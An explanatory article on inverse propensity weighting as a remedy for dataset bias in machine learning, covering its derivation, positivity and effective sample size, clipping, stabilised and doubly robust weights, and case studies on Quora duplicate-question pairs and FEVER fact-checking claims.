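# Inverse propensity weighting as a remedy for dataset bias, and where it fails

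## How weighting examples can undo a misleading correlation

Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) is a statistical method for correcting an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to members that were less likely to be included. Statisticians developed it for surveys and medical studies, and machine-learning researchers use it against dataset bias. Dataset bias is a correlation in the training data between a feature and the label that either will not hold where the model is used or should not inform its predictions there. A model trained on such data tends to learn the feature as a shortcut. IPW is meant to make the shortcut useless by giving less weight to examples that fit it and more to examples that contradict it.

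Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, give the example of a classifier that distinguishes sea turtles from tortoises. Most photographs of sea turtles have the blue of the sea in the background, while tortoises appear against many different backgrounds. A model trained to minimise its average error will probably learn to use the background rather than the feet or shell, which a marine biologist would look at. Relying on the background works well enough on the training photographs but fails on a turtle that has come ashore to lay eggs.

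In this example, the background is the bias feature, b. A photograph of a sea turtle in the water is bias-aligned because the background suggests its label, while one of a sea turtle on the beach is bias-conflicting. Bias-conflicting photographs are the only evidence against the shortcut in the training set, and there are so few that a model can get them all wrong and still have a low average error.

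### The propensity score

The idea of dividing by a probability comes from survey sampling. In 1952 the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson presented a way to estimate a population total from a sample in which some units are more likely to be selected than others. *Unequal probability sampling* describes their method, which adds up y/π over the sampled units, where y is the quantity of interest for a unit and π is the probability that the unit is selected. If a survey visits one city household in ten and one rural household in a hundred, each city household it visits counts ten times, and each rural household counts a hundred times because it also represents ninety-nine that the survey did not visit.

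Survey designers know these probabilities, but medical records don't include them. If doctors give a drug mostly to older patients, comparing treated with untreated people mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of age. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, defined the propensity score as the probability that a person receives the treatment, given that person's observed characteristics. They proved that among people with the same score, those characteristics have the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups. It is therefore enough to adjust for the score instead of for each observed characteristic separately.

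Their paper proposed matching people on the score, sorting them into subclasses by it, or using it in a regression. Weighting, which the paper did not propose, came from combining the score with the survey statisticians' practice of dividing by a probability. Each patient is weighted by one over the probability of the treatment they actually received. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* describes the weighted group as a pseudo-population in which treatment is no longer associated with the confounders (the characteristics that influence both the treatment and its result).

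For a photograph, the label corresponds to the treatment and the background to age. The propensity of a training example is the probability of its actual label given only its bias feature, here the background, and is written p(y|b). A photograph of a turtle on a beach has a low propensity because few of the beach photographs in the dataset are labeled "turtle".

### What the division does

Let p(y, b) be the share of training examples with label y and bias feature b. It factors into p(b) × p(y|b), that is, how common the background is, times how common the label is on that background. Now multiply the loss of every example (the penalty for the model's error on it) by 1/p(y|b). The total weight of the examples with label y and background b becomes

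p(b) × p(y|b) × 1/p(y|b) = p(b)

and the label has dropped out. On any given background all the labels now carry the same total weight, so with K classes each has a share of 1/K. A model that looks only at the background can do no better than guess. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, arrive at the weight by the same cancellation, starting from the ordinary training loss.

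Weighting by 1/p(y|b) also makes the labels uniform over the whole data set, which may be unwelcome. In a set of 1,000 photographs, 200 might show sea turtles, 180 at sea and 20 on land, and 800 might show tortoises, 80 at sea and 720 on land. After weighting, each animal has a total weight of 260 at sea and 740 on land. This removes the correlation between animal and background, but it also hides from the model that tortoises are four times as common. If later photographs have the original proportions, the model will label too many animals as turtles.

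Putting the overall frequency of the label into the numerator fixes this. With the weight p(y)/p(y|b), the total for label y and background b is p(y) × p(b), as it would be if label and background were unrelated. In the example, turtles get a total weight of 52 at sea against 208 for tortoises, and 148 on land against 592. Turtles therefore make up a fifth of the total weight on each background, as they do in the original set. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) derives this version, and *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) gives the same weight as p(y)p(b)/p(y, b). Both apply a general rule presented in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024), which computes an average over one distribution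 from a sample of another by multiplying each item by the ratio of the two densities.

When all classes are equally common and a share ρ of the examples is bias-aligned, the formula gives only two weights. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) uses 1/(Cρ) for the aligned examples and (C − 1)/(C(1 − ρ)) for the conflicting ones, where C is the number of classes. Both equal p(y)/p(y|b), assuming the conflicting examples are spread evenly over the wrong values of the bias feature.

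The simplest case has 1,000 photographs, 500 of each animal, with 90% of them bias-aligned:

| Photographs | Number | Propensity | Weight (1/p) | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea turtle at sea | 450 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 500 |
| Sea turtle on land | 50 | 0.1 | 10 | 500 |
| Tortoise at sea | 50 | 0.1 | 10 | 500 |
| Tortoise on land | 450 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 500 |

Before weighting, the rule "blue means turtle" is right 90% of the time. Afterwards it is right for half of the weight.

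The weights depend only on the label and the background, so they cannot change the mix of examples within a cell of the table. If the fifty turtles on land all happen to be hatchlings, weighting makes those hatchlings count for more but does not add any adult turtles on land.

An experiment by Puli and colleagues closely resembles the example in the table. They trained on 3,510 photographs of birds, with 90% of the waterbirds in front of water and 90% of the landbirds in front of land, and reversed the proportions for the test. A test in which the bias is absent or reversed is called out-of-distribution, while an in-distribution test keeps the bias of the training data. An ordinary model classified 66% of the reversed photographs correctly, their weighted model 83%, and a model trained on data without the correlation 90%. The weights account for only part of the gain, because the method also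 penalises any remaining dependence between the bias feature and what the model extracts from the image.

### The causal reading and what it assumes

Do and colleagues take the parallel with medicine literally. In their account the treatment is the class feature u, the part of the image that ought to decide the label, such as the shape of the animal. The bias feature is the confounder and the label y is the outcome. What a good classifier should learn is p(y|do(u)), the probability of the label if someone could set the shape by hand and leave the backgrounds as they are:

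p(y|do(u)) = Σ p(b) × p(y|u, b) = Σ p(y, u, b)/p(u|b), summing over all values of b.

The expression on the right is inverse propensity weighting. An ordinary average over the training data would use p(b|u) in place of p(b), so the average for a turtle's shape would mostly cover its usual blue backgrounds. Do and colleagues show that the weighted training loss is an upper bound on the target loss, the expected negative logarithm of p(y|do(u)). The two are equal when the model makes the same prediction for a given shape on every background. Since nobody observes u separately from the rest of the image, Do and colleagues substitute p(y|b) for p(u|b).

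This is one of several ways to draw the causes. In Makar and colleagues' diagram, the label and the background both cause the image. Neither causes the other, and they are correlated because of an unobserved third factor, such as where someone took the picture. Liu and colleagues prefer to treat the pixels as the cause of the annotator's label. The cancellation in the previous section is arithmetic, so it holds under any of these diagrams. The causal reading is useful mainly because it comes with the conditions of no unmeasured confounding and positivity, which Do and colleagues adopt from causal inference.

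No unmeasured confounding means that b must contain every misleading feature. If turtle photographs also tend to come from one brand of underwater camera, weights computed from the background do not balance the camera brand. In a chest X-ray experiment, Puli and colleagues took 90% of their pneumonia images from one collection and 90% of their healthy images from another, reversed this for the test, and used the border of each image, outside the lungs, as the bias feature. Weighting raised test accuracy from 37% to 61%, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but a much weaker result than with the birds. Scanners leave traces over the whole image, including the lungs, so the border may well have missed part of the bias.

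The error left after a correction is rarely known, but *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) compares a weighted estimate of a faithfulness rate with the known value. The faithfulness rate is roughly how often a language model's answer depends on its written reasoning, and the estimate used only problems that the model had solved correctly. Each problem was weighted by one over the probability of a correct solution, given the number of steps involved. No weight exceeded 3.83. The weighted estimate was 0.564, compared with a rate of 0.507 over all problems, so weighting removed 23% of the bias from selection. A more flexible propensity model removed 34%. Moderate weights therefore do not show that the propensity model includes the right variables.

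Weighting also relies on an assumption that the comparison with medicine tends to hide. It makes the background useless by itself, but a model can still use the background in combination with something else. Suppose the label and the bias feature are both numbers, and the input contains their sum plus some noise. In the balanced data this sum rises with the label, so a model will use it. But if the bias feature averages minus twice the label in a new setting, the sum falls as the label rises. Puli and colleagues show that a model trained on perfectly balanced data can then do worse than one that ignores the input, which is why they add an extra penalty. Makar and colleagues rule out the problem by assuming that everything the label contributes to the image can be recovered exactly from the image, whatever the bias feature is. For the turtles, this means being able to make out the shell on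 any background, which seems reasonable for most photographs but doubtful for murky ones.

### Scarce counterexamples

Positivity means that every label occurs with every value of the bias feature. Rosenbaum and Rubin require the same of treatments, where each person's probability of being treated must lie strictly between 0 and 1. If no tortoise appears in front of water, the propensity for that combination is zero and its inverse is undefined. The dataset also has no such photograph to weight, so weighting cannot restore the balance.

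Data sets that nearly violate positivity are trickier, because the formula still returns an answer. A standard check is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative as the weighted set. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. In the table above, 900 photographs have a weight of 1.11 and 100 have a weight of 10. The weights sum to 2,000 and their squares to about 11,111, so the effective sample size is 360, nearly two thirds less than the actual 1,000.

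If the aligned share rises to 99.5%, the strongest bias that Do and colleagues test, only five of the thousand photographs conflict with the shortcut. Each aligned photograph gets a weight of about 1.005, and each conflicting one gets a weight of 200. The weights still sum to 2,000, but their squares now sum to about 201,000, so the effective sample size falls to about 20. Each of the five conflicting photographs holds a tenth of the total weight, so a single wrong label among them would seriously harm training.

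For two equally common classes, the effective sample size is 4Nρ(1 − ρ), where N is the number of examples. Assuming exact weights, the 3,510 bird photographs had an effective size of about 1,260, which was evidently enough to learn from. The effective size grows in proportion to N, so 50,000 photographs at ρ = 99.5% would have an effective size of about 1,000.

Balancing a dataset takes more extreme weights when there are more classes. For a set with ten digits and ten colours, where 99.5% of images are aligned, Do and colleagues estimate that a conflicting image needs about 200 times the weight of an aligned one, since 0.995/0.005 is roughly 200. But if the conflicting images are spread evenly over nine wrong colours, each combination of digit and colour has only a ninth of that 0.005, and the exact ratio is close to 1,800. With a ratio of 200, aligned images would still carry about half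 of the total weight, compared with a tenth under full balance. At the exact weights, however, a sample of 1,000 images from this set would have an effective sample size of about six. Do and colleagues got their highest accuracy on conflicting images with weights capped at 200, so exact balance may not be the best target.

The usual remedy for very large weights is clipping, which caps them at a maximum value, but it can also undo much of the correction. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* uses weights on hospital data to correct for doctors ordering certain blood tests only for some patients. For one heart marker, weighting reduced the effective sample size from 4,608 episodes to 1,363, and the largest weight was about 36. Weighting raised the estimated share of positive results from 8.01% to 11.06%, and capping the most extreme 1% of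 weights at either end brought it back down to 8.61%. For another marker, the full weights raised the estimate from 9.28% to 10.87%, but capping lowered it to 8.54%, below the unweighted figure. These results show how much of the adjustment can depend on a small number of cases, but not which estimate is closest to the truth.

The effective sample size measures how noisy a weighted average is, and is less informative about what a neural network will learn from the data. Still, theory also suggests that weighting can be unstable. Kimura and Hino's survey describes exact importance weights as unbiased but numerically unstable in small samples, and Makar and colleagues add a penalty largely because weighting alone has high variance.

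### Weighting the loss or drawing the sample

There are two ways to apply the weights, and both give the same expected loss. Loss weighting uses every example as often as before but multiplies its loss by its weight. Weighted sampling leaves the loss unchanged and draws examples with probabilities proportional to their weights, so a turtle on a beach would come up nine times as often as a turtle at sea.

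However, training follows the expected loss only approximately, because each step is computed from a few examples, and the noise in those steps differs between loss weighting and weighted sampling. In *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) consider two groups, the second of which makes up 60% of the population but 10% of the sample, so each of its members needs a weight of 6. Under loss weighting, these members rarely come up and cause a very large step when they do. In a toy problem with one adjustable parameter and two minima in the loss, a run with loss weighting started next to the better minimum and ended at the worse one after a few steps. A run with weighted sampling started further from the better minimum but stayed around it.

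Do and colleagues found the opposite on images. With the true bias labels available and 0.5% of the examples conflicting, loss weighting and weighted sampling both reached about 96% on coloured digits. On small photographs where the type of image corruption was the bias feature, loss weighting reached 36.5% and weighted sampling 31.0%. On faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the bias feature, the figures were 86.5% and 78.5%. Do and colleagues attribute the gaps to diversity, since weighted sampling repeats the same few conflicting images and skips many of the aligned ones.

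The two findings can be reconciled. In An and colleagues' analysis, every member of a group has the same loss, so drawing one of them repeatedly does no harm, but it does considerable harm when the group is only five images of turtles on beaches. Do and colleagues also scaled their weights down so that the largest was 10, which works much like lowering the learning rate and limits the oversized steps. Even so, they found that loss weighting could be slow, because the aligned images then had very small weights and the network learned little from them. They solved this by starting with equal weights and moving gradually to the final ones.

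### Where the propensities come from

So far we have treated p(y|b) as known. We cannot estimate it from labelled examples alone, because they don't show which feature is the shortcut and which is the genuine one. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Nuisances via Negativa*. For any learning algorithm, there is a family of settings where a single predictor could reach 90% accuracy in every setting, but the algorithm, trained on data from one setting, gets at most 50% in another. The proof constructs two families that require conflicting predictors but share the same training distribution.

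Researchers usually supply the outside knowledge through a bias-only model, a predictor meant to use only the bias feature. They use its output as the estimated propensity when weighting the data for the main model. They build the bias-only model either from features they already suspect, such as the border of an image or the number of words two sentences share, or as a deliberately weak network, in the hope that it learns the shortcut and little else.

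One common weight for each example is 1/p, where p is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. Other common weights are 1 − p and (1 − p) raised to a power.

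## Duplicate questions on Quora: small errors in the propensity become huge weights

The question-and-answer site Quora wants one page for each distinct question, so that someone who asks for the most populous US state finds the same answers as someone who asks which state has the most inhabitants. To help researchers build software that spots duplicates, it released over 400,000 pairs of questions, each labeled for whether the two mean the same thing. Researchers have widely used the pairs to test how well models compare sentences.

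Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, predicted the duplicate labels without using the text of the questions and got 79.63% of the test pairs right. Half of the test pairs are duplicates, so guessing would score 50%. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and gave it three counts for each pair: how often the first question occurs in the dataset, how often the second does, and how many other questions the dataset pairs with both. The number of shared partners alone gave 79.66%. A forest that used 15 simple features of the text, such as the share of words in common, reached only 68.20%. A neural network given the full text of both questions reached 82.58%, about three points more than the forest that used the three counts.

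The counts are the bias feature here, and they predict the label because of how Quora assembled the pairs. According to its release notes, reproduced in Kaggle's *First Quora Dataset Release*, the original sampling returned many more duplicates than non-duplicates, so Quora added negative examples. Some of these were pairs of "related questions", which cover similar topics but have different meanings. Zhang and colleagues suspect that questions from the added pairs occur only a few times, while those from the original sample keep recurring. The data fit this explanation, since two questions that both occur often are usually duplicates, while a frequent question and a rare one usually aren't. The counts wouldn't help classify a new pair of questions from Quora's users, because new questions don't come with a record of how often they appear in a dataset.

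Zhang and colleagues checked six datasets of sentence pairs and found that the counts helped predict the labels in four of them, though the effect was usually much smaller than on Quora. In SNLI, whose sentence pairs were written by crowd workers, using the counts raised accuracy from 33.7% to 36.6%, probably because some workers reused the same sentence for many prompts.

A model that reads only the text never receives the counts, but it can evidently learn to recognise questions that occur only once in the dataset from something in their wording. Zhang and colleagues trained a Siamese LSTM, a neural network that processes both questions in the same way and compares the results. They then paired each of 517,970 questions with itself. Every such pair is a duplicate, but the network gave lower scores to the questions that occur only once.

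### Undoing the selection

To compute weights, Zhang and colleagues imagine a larger, "leakage-neutral" dataset from which Quora's pairs are a selection. Each pair in it has a text x, a label y, the features l that governed the sampling, and a sampling intention s. The intention is 1 if the people building the dataset want a duplicate at that moment and 0 if they want a non-duplicate. They keep the pair if s = y and discard it otherwise. The method rests on two assumptions about the imagined dataset:

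- P(Y|L) = P(Y): the sampling features do not help to predict the label.
- P(S|X, Y, L) = P(S|L): the intention depends only on the sampling features, and not on the text or the label once those are known.

Zhang and colleagues used the three counts in place of the real sampling features, which nobody outside Quora has. They trained a random forest to estimate r, the share of duplicates among the released pairs with given counts. A forest trained on the same pair whose propensity it estimates could partly memorise the label and return a propensity near 1, leaving the pair almost uncorrected. To prevent this, they used cross-prediction, splitting the data into 100 parts and predicting the labels in each part with a forest trained on the other 99.

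The next step turns r into the probability of the intention. If π is the share of duplicates in the imagined dataset, Bayes' rule and the two assumptions give

P(S=1|l) = (1 − π)r / ((1 − π)r + π(1 − r)).

With π = 0.5 this is r, and the weight 1/P(S=y|l) is one over the propensity. For r = 0.9, a duplicate would get a weight of 1.11 and a non-duplicate 10. With π = 0.4 the weights become 1.07 and 14.5, and duplicates hold exactly 40% of the total weight at those counts. Zhang and colleagues chose π so that weighting left the overall balance between duplicates and non-duplicates unchanged.

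They prove that this removes the bias exactly if the probabilities are right. For any classifier and any loss, the average loss over the released pairs, with weights w = P(S=Y)/P(S=y|l), equals the ordinary average loss over the imagined dataset. The proof writes the distribution of the released pairs as

P(x, y, l | S=Y) = P(x, y, l) × P(S=y|x, y, l)/P(S=Y) = P(x, y, l) × P(S=y|l)/P(S=Y).

The first equality is Bayes' rule, and the second uses the assumption about the intention. Multiplying by w cancels the fraction and leaves P(x, y, l), the distribution of the imagined dataset. The numerator of w is the same for every pair, so we can omit it during training. The denominator must be greater than zero, which is the positivity condition again.

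### What the weights achieved

After scaling to an average of 1, the weights ranged from 0.51 to 4,953.17. Each weight is the inverse of a probability, so it was at least 1 before scaling, and the scaling must have divided every weight by at least 1.96. The largest original weight was therefore at least about 9,700, and the smallest estimated propensity was at most about 0.0001. One pair out of about 400,000 carried more than 1% of the total weight, which alone limits the effective sample size to about 6,500.

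Zhang and colleagues applied the weights by weighted sampling, to keep such pairs from causing violent training steps. If the heaviest pair was in the training set, it would have filled about three of the 256 places in an average batch. They trained the Siamese LSTM ten times with the weights and ten times without, and averaged the accuracies (in %):

| Method | Ordinary Quora test | Weighted Quora test | Questions paired with themselves | MSRP | SICK |
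|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 50.00 | 51.62 | – | – | – |
| Counts only | 79.63 | 54.40 | – | – | – |
| Unweighted network | 83.97 | 78.76 | 89.46 | 51.94 | 64.95 |
| Weighted network | 82.90 | 80.11 | 92.62 | 56.77 | 66.05 |

The weighted test applies the same kind of weights to the test pairs to estimate how accurate a model would be on the imagined dataset. This is useful when nobody has an unbiased test set. Weighting appears to lower accuracy by about one point on the ordinary test, but raises it by 1.35 points on the weighted test. The classifier that uses only the counts loses nearly all of its advantage on the weighted test.

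However, the training and test weights come from the same estimated propensities, so an error in them could favour the weighted network in both places. The other datasets provide a more independent check. MSRP contains pairs of sentences that may be paraphrases, and SICK contains pairs that people scored for relatedness. The weighted network did better on both. Its scores for questions paired with themselves also varied less with how often a question occurs.

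These gains are less convincing than they look. Always choosing the most frequent label on MSRP's test set scores 66.5%, well above either network's score. Most MSRP pairs are paraphrases and every question paired with itself is a duplicate, so a network that answered "duplicate" more often would score higher on both tests. SICK is the fairest of the three comparisons because the cut-off that Zhang and colleagues chose gives it about as many positive as negative pairs, and the gain there was only 1.1 points.

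### An error of one in a thousand

If the weights were exact, the counts would be useless on the weighted test, apart from chance. But the classifier that sees only the counts still scored 54.40%, compared with 51.62% for the most frequent label. Its advantage fell from 29.6 points to 2.8, so weighting removed about nine tenths of it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remainder to errors in the estimated propensities, which matter most near zero. The following table shows what an error of 0.001 does to the weight:

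| True propensity | Correct weight | Weight if the estimate is 0.001 too high | Weight if the estimate is 0.001 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.996 | 2.004 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 91 | 111 |
| 0.002 | 500 | 333 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 909 | none (estimate below zero) |

A small error d in the propensity p changes the weight by roughly d/p², which is four times the error at p = 0.5 and 10,000 times the error at p = 0.01. No classifier can reliably avoid such small errors in the propensity with the data available. Among 1,000 pairs with the same counts, a propensity of 0.0001 would produce 0.1 exceptions on average and a propensity of 0.0011 would produce 1.1, so the forest would often have to tell them apart by whether it saw one exception or none.

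The errors also don't cancel out. If the true propensity is 0.002 and the estimates are equally often 0.001 too high and 0.001 too low, they are right on average, but the resulting weights average 667 instead of 500. Noise in the estimates therefore tends to give bias-conflicting examples too much weight. A forest can also err in the other direction if it lumps together pairs with rather different counts. Its propensities will then be too moderate, and some of the shortcut will survive the weighting. That may have happened on the weighted Quora test.

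### Assumptions that the selected pairs cannot test

Better propensities would not show whether the imagined dataset resembles real questions. Suppose 90% of the released pairs with five shared partners are duplicates. Quora may have mostly kept the duplicates among such pairs, even though they are no more likely than others to be duplicates. Or 90% of all such pairs may be duplicates, and the selection had nothing to do with it. The released pairs would look the same either way, but the weights are right only if the selection caused the pattern. The second explanation is plausible because two questions that both duplicate a third must also duplicate each other, so shared partners can be evidence of duplication.

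Telling which of these explanations is right would require the discarded pairs. *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) makes the general point that a model of why data are missing cannot be tested against the data, because the test would need the missing data. Data are "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on unobserved values. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) explains that the observed data alone then cannot determine the quantities of interest, so the analyst has to add assumptions.

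The assumption about the sampling intention also fits poorly with Quora's release notes. Quora took some of its negative pairs from related questions, so the text influenced which pairs Quora selected. The assumption could still hold if the counts captured all of that influence, but three counts seem unlikely to do so. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how far their assumptions hold for Quora, or how close the leakage-neutral dataset is to the real world.

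They ask dataset providers to describe their sampling in more detail, and perhaps to publish official weights. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose similar record-keeping for chatbots and recommendation systems, which choose what to show partly at random. The system would log at least one item it could have shown but didn't, along with an estimate of how likely that item was compared with the one it showed. An analyst with this log would not have to reconstruct the selection from its results.

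### Limiting the weights

When no such record exists, the simplest way to limit extreme weights is clipping. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* (Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) describes a version that raises every propensity below some ε to ε, so with ε = 0.05 no weight can exceed 20. Clipping introduces a bias that remains however large the sample gets.

A second paper from Zhang and Bai's group, *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), uses a smoother weight, 1/((1 − ε)p + ε), which never exceeds 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, propensities of 0.0001 and 0.0011 give weights of 99 and 90, where the plain inverse would give 10,000 and 909.

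The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers who write hypotheses leave hints in the wording, so a classifier can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. Zhang and colleagues estimated propensities from the hypotheses, used them to weight the SNLI data, and trained a small network on the weighted hypotheses to check for remaining hints. They measured its performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. On SNLI's test set, the AUC was 0.85 without weights and 0.53 with weights smoothed by ε = 0.01. With unsmoothed weights it was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

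On MultiNLI, another dataset, unsmoothed weights lowered the AUC from 0.73 to 0.44. The network had overcorrected, learning to avoid the label that the hints suggest. Zhang and colleagues again attribute this to imperfect propensities. Noise tends to inflate the largest weights, which would have this effect.

Unsmoothed weights, supposedly the exact correction, also harmed a model that read both sentences. After training on MultiNLI, it classified 56.7% of the SICK pairs correctly without weights, 53.0% with unsmoothed weights and 58.4% with the partial correction given by ε = 0.1. Its accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 76.2% to 58.9% with unsmoothed weights, but only to 71.5% with ε = 0.1.

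Another response is to change the numerator and use the weight p(y)/p(y|b), which kept turtles and tortoises in their original proportions. *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* calls this stabilising the weights. Stabilised weights average 1, and *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) presents them as a way to reduce variance.

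Stabilised weights help most when one label is rare. Zhang, Bai and colleagues derived them for online comments in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020). They assumed that selection depends on a comment's label and identity terms but leaves the frequency of those terms unchanged. In their data, 9.6% of all comments are toxic, but 57.4% of those containing the word "gay" are. If a toxic comment's identity terms don't change the probability that it is toxic, its plain weight would be 10.4 because toxic comments are rare, but its stabilised weight is 1. For comments containing "gay", the stabilised weight is 2.1 if the comment is harmless and 0.17 if it is toxic.

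But a stabilised weight still has the propensity in its denominator. For two equally common labels the new numerator is 0.5, so a weight of 10,000 only falls to 5,000. Zhang and colleagues had already scaled their Quora weights to an average of 1, and the largest was still 4,953. In *Estimation of the marginal effect of regular drug use on multiple sclerosis*, some weights exceeded 1,000,000 even after stabilisation, and the researchers had to trim them.

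### Adding an outcome model

Doubly robust correction takes a different approach and makes the result depend less on the weights. It adds an outcome model, which predicts the quantity of interest for every item, including those that the selection left out. The weights then only have to correct the outcome model's errors. *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random* (2024) gives the formula for film or product ratings, where users rate only some of the items. The estimated average loss is the mean over all user–item pairs of

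ê + o(e − ê)/p̂,

where e is the true loss on a pair, ê is the outcome model's guess at it, o is 1 if the user rated the item and 0 otherwise, and p̂ is the estimated probability of a rating. If the true probability is p, each pair adds an expected error of

(e − ê) × (p − p̂)/p̂.

This is zero if either the guess or the propensity is right. Suppose the true propensity is 0.0011 and the estimate is 0.0001, which makes the second factor 10. If the true loss is 0.8 and the outcome model's guess is 0.7, the pair contributes an error of 1. Weighting alone is equivalent to always guessing zero, so the error would be 8.

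Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch illustrate the benefit with data on 2,330 children, some of whom took part in school meal programmes. They estimated the programmes' effect on body mass index with simple linear models, then added squared terms and interactions. This moved the plain weighted estimate from −1.52 to +0.70, but a standard doubly robust estimate only from −0.02 to −0.41. But simply dividing by the sum of the weights in each group also kept the change small, from −0.16 to −0.44, without an outcome model. The true effect is unknown, so these figures show how stable the estimates are, not how accurate.

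A doubly robust method can still fail when both of its models are wrong. Its expected error is a product of the two models' errors, and a small p̂ makes that product large even if the outcome model is only slightly wrong. In one of the two simulation studies by Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, the standard doubly robust method did worse than either weighting or an outcome model alone when both of its models were wrong. Li, Zheng and Wu show in *StableDR* (2022) that the bias and variance of doubly robust methods have no upper limit as propensities approach zero. Practitioners therefore tend to limit the weights here as well. For example, *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) trims them at the 1st and 99th percentiles.

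For Quora, an outcome model would have to learn to predict the network's loss on the kinds of pairs that the selection mostly removed from the few that remain. These same pairs make the propensities so hard to estimate. Li and colleagues warn that doubly robust methods rely on this kind of extrapolation.

A recent attempt to train a neural network this way achieved about the same accuracy as weighting alone, but at a lower cost. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, worked with diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Their models generate an item from a label and some other attributes. When label and attributes are correlated in the training data, the models do badly on rare combinations. Sakurai and Yamanishi start from an ordinary trained model and fine-tune it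 towards a corrected target:

base prediction + w × (true noise − base prediction).

The weight w is stabilised and uses propensities from 5-fold cross-prediction. On average, the target's error is (1 − w) times the base model's error, so it is smaller in magnitude than the base model's only if w lies between 0 and 2. All weights were therefore clipped at 1.9.

The formula also shows that the method protects better against wrong weights than against a wrong base model. Wrong weights do no harm if the base model is right, but if it is wrong, correct weights push it in the right direction while the target is exact only where w = 1. Sakurai and Yamanishi therefore claim only a "pseudo-doubly robust" property.

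They tested the method on two artificial datasets of 5,000 points each, measuring the distance between generated and true points for rare combinations of label and attributes. On the harder dataset, the median distance was 4.79 for the base model, 3.77 for a model trained from scratch with weights, and 3.66 for the doubly robust version. Results varied too much between runs to separate the last two. On the easier dataset, all three were similar, at 0.73, 0.70 and 0.72. The advantage of fine-tuning was shorter training, at 40 passes through the data compared with 100 to 200 from scratch, but this only saves time for someone who already has a base model.

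Sakurai and Yamanishi also replaced the weights with random numbers between 0 and 1.9. On the harder dataset, fine-tuning with these random weights still reduced the median distance from 4.57 to 4.23, nearly a third of the improvement the estimated weights brought. Part of the benefit evidently came from further training with bounded weights, regardless of their values.

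## Fact-checking claims: what accuracy the weights cost

Weighting the Quora pairs lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set by about one point. This loss is harmless outside the dataset if the model has only stopped relying on the shortcut, but the model may also have learned less about the task. FEVER, a dataset for training fact-checking software, is well suited to investigating this because much of its bias is in a few recognisable phrases.

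Each FEVER example pairs a claim with evidence from Wikipedia. A model must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to tell. The training set has 80,035 supported claims, 29,775 refuted ones and 35,639 without enough evidence. The development set, which researchers use to compare models, has 6,666 of each.

### Claims that give away their labels

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained BERT to label the claims without any evidence. This language model, which had already learned from Wikipedia, got 61.7% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. NSMN, the leading system in the FEVER competition, also used the evidence and got 69.7%.

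The main giveaway is negation. FEVER's annotators produced false claims by altering existing ones, and phrases such as "did not", "failed to" and "yet to" came in that way. Of the training claims with "did not", 83% have the label "refuted", though only a fifth of all training claims do. In the development set the share is 90%. To find these phrases, Schuster and colleagues ranked word pairs by local mutual information,

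LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log(p(l|w)/p(l)),

where w is the phrase and l the label. The first factor keeps rare phrases from topping the list just because the few claims that contain them happen to share a label.

A model could also label a claim correctly by using general knowledge from pretraining. To measure this, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler network on the claims twice. It reached 57.3% accuracy with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones, so general knowledge added about three points. The other 21 points above guessing must have come from FEVER itself. General knowledge may contribute more to BERT's accuracy, because BERT encodes more of it than those word representations do.

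### A test set where the claim is no help

To measure whether models use the evidence, Schuster and colleagues took existing pairs and wrote a new pair for each, with the same label but the opposite facts. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives two more, with the other label. One group of four looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence: he played for the Lakers for 13 seasons | Evidence: he played for the Giants and no other team |
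|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | Refuted (original pair) | Supported |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | Supported | Refuted (written pair) |

Each claim occurs once with each label, and so does each piece of evidence. Any phrase in either therefore has a propensity of exactly 0.5, and a model that uses only the claim can do no better than guess on the full set. Schuster and colleagues built 956 pairs this way from 239 originals, leaving out the "not enough information" label. Two people who checked 285 of the pairs agreed with the labels in 94% of cases.

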